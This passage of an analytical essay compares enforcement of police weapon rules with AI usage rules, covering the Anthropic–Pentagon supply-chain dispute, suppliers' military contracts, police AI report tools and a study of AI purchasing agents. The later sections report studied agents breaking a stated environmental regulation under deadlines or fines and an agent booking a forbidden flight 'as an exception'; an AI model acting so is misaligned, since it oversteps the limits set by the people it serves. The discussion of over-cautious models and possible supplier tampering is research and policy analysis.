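chance that a tampered model reaches soldiers = chance that the supplier tampers with it × chance that testing misses the change

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of an AI system before approving it. To take invented figures, if there were a 2% chance of tampering and the tests missed one change in four, the risk of undetected tampering would be 0.5%. Officials might accept that risk in a system that summarises reports but not in one that helps to aim missiles.

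The two sides disagreed mainly about how likely tampering was. Michael thought Anthropic's stubbornness over the contract and its criticism in the press made it more likely. Anthropic pointed out that it had stated its objections openly and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use its executive had asked about. A company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

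A model can also fail a soldier without sabotage, because its training has made it too cautious. That is a reason to test every supplier's models, including those from companies that accept all lawful uses. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United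 States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage or other covert subversion | Includes manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
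| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Could the Pentagon act first and hear Anthropic later? | No | Yes, because of the urgency |

The first four rows explain most of the difference. Lin thought Congress wrote section 3252 to stop hidden attacks on military systems, which an open argument about contract terms is not. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion, quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. But they held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. They said they had "no quarrel" with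 Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered only deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions, because the law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested a narrower purpose.

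The courts applied different laws, but their disagreement about free speech was over the government's motive. Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under these restrictions, or stricter ones, for two years, had given it a top secret clearance, and had raised no security concern until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth then attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

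Each explanation fits some of the facts. Hegseth's January order had made the two restrictions unacceptable in any AI contract, so the Pentagon had a reason to drop Anthropic even if Amodei had never spoken in public. But the January order doesn't explain why Hegseth also ordered military contractors to cut all their commercial ties with the company. The government conceded in Lin's court that no statute gave him that power. The appeals court was reviewing only the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain, a decision that is much easier to connect to the contract dispute.

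On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

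The courts can protect a supplier from punishment for insisting on its usage policy, but they can't make the government buy the product on those terms. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to accept the two restrictions, because Lin's rulings left it free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

### Replacing Claude

Hegseth had said that Anthropic would provide its services for no more than six months, which meant until 27 August, but the Pentagon missed that target. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work that ran through Palantir had moved months earlier.

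The Pentagon had plenty of alternatives by then. On 1 May it had announced contracts with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). At the end of August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, where staff could already use Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

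Michael said soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on any single model. If the Pentagon keeps several models running on its classified networks, it should need much less time to replace the next supplier that objects.

### What the competitors accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Trump's order against Anthropic (Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026)). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026)). These limits sound much like the two that the Pentagon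 had just rejected.

The difference may be in the wording. "Human responsibility" could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that an officer is accountable for whatever the weapon does. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" is clearer, but people could still disagree about whether it covers a system in which an officer approves every target after a two-second glance.

The Intercept sued for the suppliers' contracts with the Pentagon and obtained more than 400 pages. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI originally signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to brief officials on their technology, predict its dangers, and build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

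OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The public therefore can't tell who decides whether the military has crossed one of OpenAI's limits, or what the company may do about it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. Their agreements on classified networks may have one, but The Intercept was still waiting for those.

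OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. It also said its tools refuse these uses. If so, the Pentagon accepted a model that might decline a task during an operation, which is close to what it said it feared from Anthropic. Two of the released documents asked OpenAI to minimise such refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

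Google has said less about its limits. In 2025 it dropped its ban on using AI for surveillance and for technology mainly meant to injure people. The Intercept quotes a Google comment on that year's contract that is about innovation and efficiency. Google, xAI and Anthropic didn't answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

Written limits don't help a supplier notice a breach. Reporters asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, and he said he didn't know. The Wall Street Journal had reported in March that the military was using Claude in that war to identify targets, among other things. Using Claude in the strike wouldn't necessarily have broken Anthropic's policy, since a person may have chosen the target, but the company had no way to check.

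OpenAI may see somewhat more, because its contract allows it to place engineers inside military commands. But the engineers are there to help officials use the system, and secrecy rules might prevent an engineer who noticed a breach from telling managers without a security clearance.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Microsoft is a rare example of a supplier that enforced its terms against a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit kept much of this material in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

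Microsoft hadn't found this itself. After staff protests, it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said in May 2025 that it had no evidence anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

The newspaper's report led to a second review. Microsoft had promised customers privacy, so it examined its own business records and internal messages rather than the unit's files. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff on 25 September that the review had found evidence to support parts of the report, including records of how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. A supplier that can't read a customer's data can therefore still learn from its bills that the customer keeps an enormous archive, but a reporter or an insider may have to find out what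 is in it.

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI, but continued the rest of its work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If that is right, the surveillance may have continued even after Microsoft stopped the unit from using its services.

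### What gives a supplier leverage

The deterrence calculation used earlier for police officers also works for a government that is tempted to break a supplier's rule. Here the sanction is the loss of the product:

expected cost of a breach = chance that the supplier finds out × chance that it then withdraws × cost of replacing the product

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden use is worth $10 million to a ministry and replacing the supplier would cost $100 million. If the supplier has a 10% chance of finding out and would then withdraw half the time, the expected cost is $5 million, so the rule doesn't deter the ministry. If the supplier were certain to find out and withdraw, the expected cost would be $100 million. But if switching to a competitor cost only $2 million, the ministry would break the rule even knowing it would be caught.

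On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic had almost no chance of discovering a breach by itself. The Pentagon could keep running the versions it had, so Anthropic could withdraw only slowly, by refusing to supply new ones. Microsoft ran the service on its own computers, so it could disable an account at once, as AI suppliers do with ordinary customers.

Withdrawing can also cost the supplier a great deal. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its Pentagon-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than the loss of one contract worth up to $200 million. More than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. The government's lawyers replied that the company's valuation had risen and that it hadn't yet lost its federal contracts. Lin thought that was because she had suspended the measures. The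 prospect of such losses will probably make other suppliers hesitate to refuse a similar demand. Microsoft risked much less by disabling some services for one unit while keeping its other Israeli military business.

Competition can also push a supplier towards stricter terms. After OpenAI signed its agreement, current and former employees publicly criticised the agreement and more people uninstalled ChatGPT, according to a report by Stephanie Palazzolo. Within days, OpenAI amended the contract to rule out domestic surveillance using commercially obtained data. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use OpenAI's services. Public pressure won at least one written limit, although outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon is keeping to it.

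The Pentagon fought hard over two restrictions even though it could probably have broken them without Anthropic noticing. Hegseth may simply have objected to a company setting terms for the military. But written terms may also affect what a government does even when the supplier can't see how its product is used. Palantir had agreed to Anthropic's policy too, and its staff or the Pentagon's lawyers might have refused to help with a forbidden use. An employee who knew about the policy could also have told a journalist about a violation. Under a contract that permits all lawful uses, an official who objects to one of those uses can no longer cite the supplier's terms.

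If the leading suppliers had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or build its own. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But each company can gain business by giving way first, and OpenAI had a deal within hours. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the limits into law. For example, a ban on mass surveillance using purchased data would apply whichever model the Pentagon used, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer permit that surveillance. Inspectors with security clearances could then check for breaches on networks that the suppliers can't see.

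## How far does evidence from police weapons apply to AI?

The police evidence is a better guide to why AI rules fail than to how often operators will break them. AI suppliers can log how their products are used and update them more easily than weapon makers can. But misuse of AI is harder to notice, and the people harmed often don't know about it. The comparison is weakest for general-purpose chatbots, because nobody can list in advance everything an officer might ask one to do.

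### What makes AI rules easier or harder to enforce

Breaches of rules for AI-drafted police reports are harder to see than most breaches with weapons. A foam round makes a noise and may leave a bruise, while a false sentence in a report looks just like a true one. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) tested AI models that turn body-camera footage into written descriptions. Even among models that ranked well, 13.6% to 29.5% of the events they described had no support in the footage, and they attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances to the wrong speaker. A supervisor has to watch the recording to find out whether an officer corrected such mistakes.

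Logging should be easier for AI than for police weapons, since software can store every request and answer at little cost. But it matters who holds the log and what it contains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found that Axon's report-writing software, Draft One, doesn't keep the original draft. *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* includes Axon's reply that its system permanently records each use and that police agencies can retrieve the record. An agency can then prove that an officer used the software, but may not be able to tell what the officer corrected.

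If an officer uses a free chatbot on a personal phone, the chatbot's supplier may have the only log, and the police may not know it exists. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, looked for American guidance on this and found no rule for police from any authority above the individual agency. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data doesn't mention chatbots. Two state police forces have their own rules. Washington's force bans unauthorised AI applications on its devices, and Illinois's force bans staff from entering criminal justice information into public AI systems.

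Rules for AI should be easier to follow than rules for weapons, because an officer writing a report is under less time pressure than one under attack. But having time isn't enough, since detectives with months to investigate a face recognition match often failed to look for other evidence.

When a tool is used more often, reviewing every use becomes harder, but estimating the compliance rate becomes easier. If 500 officers each used a chatbot three times a shift and worked 200 shifts a year, they would use it 300,000 times a year, and reviewing each use for ten minutes would take 50,000 hours. A random sample of 400 uses would take about 67 hours to review, and if 5% of them broke the rules, the true rate would probably be within about two percentage points of that. But if one use in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, the sample would have only a 4% chance of including such a case.

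AI suppliers that run their own models can change or withdraw a product far more easily than weapon makers can. Suppliers of open-weight models have less control than weapon makers, because a downloaded model keeps working, while police eventually run out of foam rounds and must buy more.

Even with a hosted product, the deploying organisation may control the limits. According to Police Magazine, Draft One's default settings allow drafts only for minor incidents, not arrests or felonies, but each agency can allow more types of incident. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), which discusses a Mother Jones investigation, reports that many departments trying the software don't disclose that they use AI to write reports.

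That secrecy makes AI rules harder to enforce, because many investigations begin with a complaint. Someone hit by a foam round knows it, even if they can't tell which agency fired, but a defendant may never learn that software wrote a false statement about them. According to *From Weapons to Events*, a defendant contesting the statement would need to know that AI produced it and would also need the footage, the model version, the output log and the error rates. Police hold the footage and the logs.

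Suppliers may also prefer to keep the use of their technology hidden. The ACLU describes a training slideshow in which Vigilant, a licence-plate reader company, recommended that officers leave the technology out of their reports where they could. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that British police forces had published only two entries under the government's transparency standard for algorithms by 2025.

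### Testing a launcher and testing a chatbot

The remaining difference is how narrow the tool's purpose is. Relins and Birks argue that existing rules for police AI assume a tool with one job. Such rules are meant to ensure that the tool is accurate and unbiased, and that someone can explain its results and is accountable for them.

Developers who build a narrow tool normally have to measure its errors. The work is also slow and expensive, which keeps the number of such tools small enough for outsiders to examine. With a general-purpose model, an officer can create a new tool by typing a prompt. Testing becomes optional, and the results for one task are weak evidence of how the model will perform on the next. Police guidance often calls for experts to evaluate the system first, but Relins and Birks say that these experts would have no agreed criteria or methods.

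A foam-round launcher is narrow in this sense. Engineers can fire 100 rounds at a target from several distances and measure where they land and how hard they hit. The results should apply to other launchers of the same model that fire the same round. The launcher doesn't decide whom to shoot, so any bias comes from the officer, who must also explain and answer for the shot.

A police force might approve a chatbot for "paperwork". An officer could then use it to correct spelling, draft an account of an arrest, summarise a 300-page file or assess whether the evidence supports a charge. The force cannot judge the summaries by how well the chatbot corrects spelling. The chatbot might also describe one man as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour. Each report would look reasonable by itself, so a supervisor would have to compare many to notice the pattern. If the officer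 asks the chatbot why it chose a word, it can give a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

Officers still sign reports written by AI, but that may not settle who is responsible for them. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to discuss 13 uses of AI. Some participants doubted that police could hold officers responsible for these reports without losing the time the software was supposed to save.

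The time savings are doubtful. The ACLU (2024) cites a randomised trial in one department in which officers with the software wrote reports no faster than those without it. Fradella and White (2026) also report in *AI is writing police reports* that studies found no time savings, and that the software can introduce errors even when officers review its drafts. Relins and Birks argued that police must choose between saving time and reviewing properly, but this evidence suggests they may do neither.

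The contrast between projectile weapons and chatbots is less sharp than Relins and Birks suggest. Firing-range tests don't cover the decision to fire into a crowd, which is as open-ended as much of what officers ask a chatbot. A narrow purpose makes good testing possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the printed safe distances for many projectiles are poorly validated.

Police can also make a chatbot's job narrower. If they allow it to do only one task, such as listing the events in a recording, researchers can measure its errors, as *From Weapons to Events* did:

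errors left in a report = events described × share unsupported × share of errors the officer misses

At the lowest error rate in that study, a report with 20 events would contain about 2.7 unsupported events. If the officer missed one error in five, a figure assumed here for illustration, about one error would remain for every two reports. A police force could use such numbers to decide whether the software is good enough.

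Relins and Birks could reply that this test doesn't measure what the model leaves out or how it slants the wording, and that the results apply to only one version of the model. Both limits are real, but the second also applies to police weapons, since a new type of foam round needs a new test too. Their argument is therefore strong against approving a chatbot for paperwork in general, but weaker against approving it for one tested task. They want an independent body to decide when the evidence is good enough to end their proposed pause. That body would also publish its methods and require new tests when a supplier changes the model.

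### When the operator is an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task with little human involvement, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. The agent itself may be the operator that has to follow the usage rules, a situation with no counterpart in policing.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve language models the job of purchasing assistant at an invented company. An employee wanted toner cartridges. Three vendors charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. Two others held an environmental certificate but charged $5,200 or more and took at least a week. The researchers instructed the assistant to watch costs and also described a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. They counted a recommendation as compliant if the assistant chose a certified vendor.

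The study tested three wordings of the rule at four levels of enforcement, running each combination 25 times. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures overstate rule-breaking because one wording said that using a certified vendor was "not mandatory". The table gives results for four of the models under the other two wordings. The firm wording said that the regulation "requires" certified vendors, while the neutral one said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases.

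| Model | Firm wording, no fine | Firm wording, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

The small fine was $2,400, and the instructions described being caught as "unlikely but possible". If that means a 20% chance, the expected fine was $480, while breaking the rule saved at least $2,100. A deterrence calculation therefore predicts a violation with or without the fine, yet ten of the twelve models complied every time under the firm wording with no fine. Adding a penalty should also never make a violation more attractive, but it did for some models. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they treated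 it as a price. Five models still complied every time with the small fine. With a large and likely fine, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%.

Urgency had the strongest effect. Under the neutral wording and the small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when the employee mentioned a deadline. Telling the models to obey the law whatever the employee asked restored one of them to 100%, but the other eleven stayed at 45% or below. The deadline created a real conflict because the certified vendors were slower, so a compliant assistant would have had to tell the employee that the cartridges would be late.

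*Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using a plane. It searched for trains first, and booked a flight "as an exception" only after finding that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) points out that the right response to such impossible tasks is to refuse.

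News about other companies also affected compliance in the purchasing experiment. When the instructions mentioned that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance under the neutral wording and small fine rose from 8% to 92%, and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant for only two models. A manager's permission to choose any vendor reduced compliance to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine.

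The violations were easier to spot than many police violations. In 96% of 6,743 non-compliant answers, the model mentioned the regulation before or while recommending something that violated it. Many non-compliant models also changed their answer when the employee asked them to double-check. A company could also have its purchasing software reject uncertified vendors, whatever the agent recommends. Like the Taser's time limit, this works only for rules that a machine can check.

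These results come from one simulated purchase, and the models only made recommendations. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, so the most capable commercial models might behave differently. The results also exclude answers that named no vendor, which made up as much as 12.7% of a model's total.

The experiment can't show how police officers would respond. A model has no pay or career to lose, and the company would have paid the fine described in the instructions. Each conversation started afresh, so the models couldn't learn from experience whether anybody enforced the rule. Where they behaved like people, they may have been reproducing patterns from human writing, possibly including accounts of the daycare study.

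But the researchers could change one sentence and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real arrest, so their results can suggest ideas to test on people. For example, if the penalty for a chokehold is a few vacation days, officers might see chokeholds as allowed for anyone willing to lose those days. Publicising a colleague's punishment might deter officers more than a written warning, as the fall in chokehold complaints after Eric Garner's death also suggests.

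The results apply more directly to companies that use agents. These companies can run the same test before choosing a model, whereas a police force can't watch a recruit make the same arrest 25 times. The test also matters more for an agent, because a company may use copies of one model for thousands of purchases, and all the copies will share its weaknesses.

### Are police too unusual to learn from?

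Police officers may be a poor guide to how other operators behave. Police work selects people who are willing to use force, and their colleagues may protect them when they break a rule. Qualified immunity can shield them from lawsuits, and when plaintiffs win, cities pay nearly all the damages. An office worker who puts customer data into a chatbot usually has no such protection, and their employer may be able to dismiss them within days. If these differences explain most police violations, the police record makes AI rules look harder to enforce than they would be in a bank or a hospital.

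Evidence from police weapons could also understate how often people break AI rules. Officers receive weapons training and often have to report each use of force, while many people who use chatbots at work get no training and don't have to report their use. Almost half the employees in the international survey described earlier admitted breaking their employer's AI policy, even though they had no police culture or legal immunity to encourage them.

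The best reply to the objection is that police forces now use AI themselves. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found that a small but growing number of departments in the state use it to help write reports. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their reports. The supervisors, unions and courts that deal with officers who break weapons rules will also deal with those who break AI rules. A department that approves nearly every street stop without spotting the unlawful ones is unlikely to review AI-written reports much better.

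This reply doesn't extend to banks or hospitals. The police evidence can suggest what to check in those settings, such as whether anyone reviews the records and acts on them, but the rates at which police broke the rules don't apply there.

Even among police, the evidence comes mostly from big departments such as New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that about three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few IT staff. An agency that small may have nobody to audit 400 AI-written reports and may have to rely on the supplier to tell it whether the software works.
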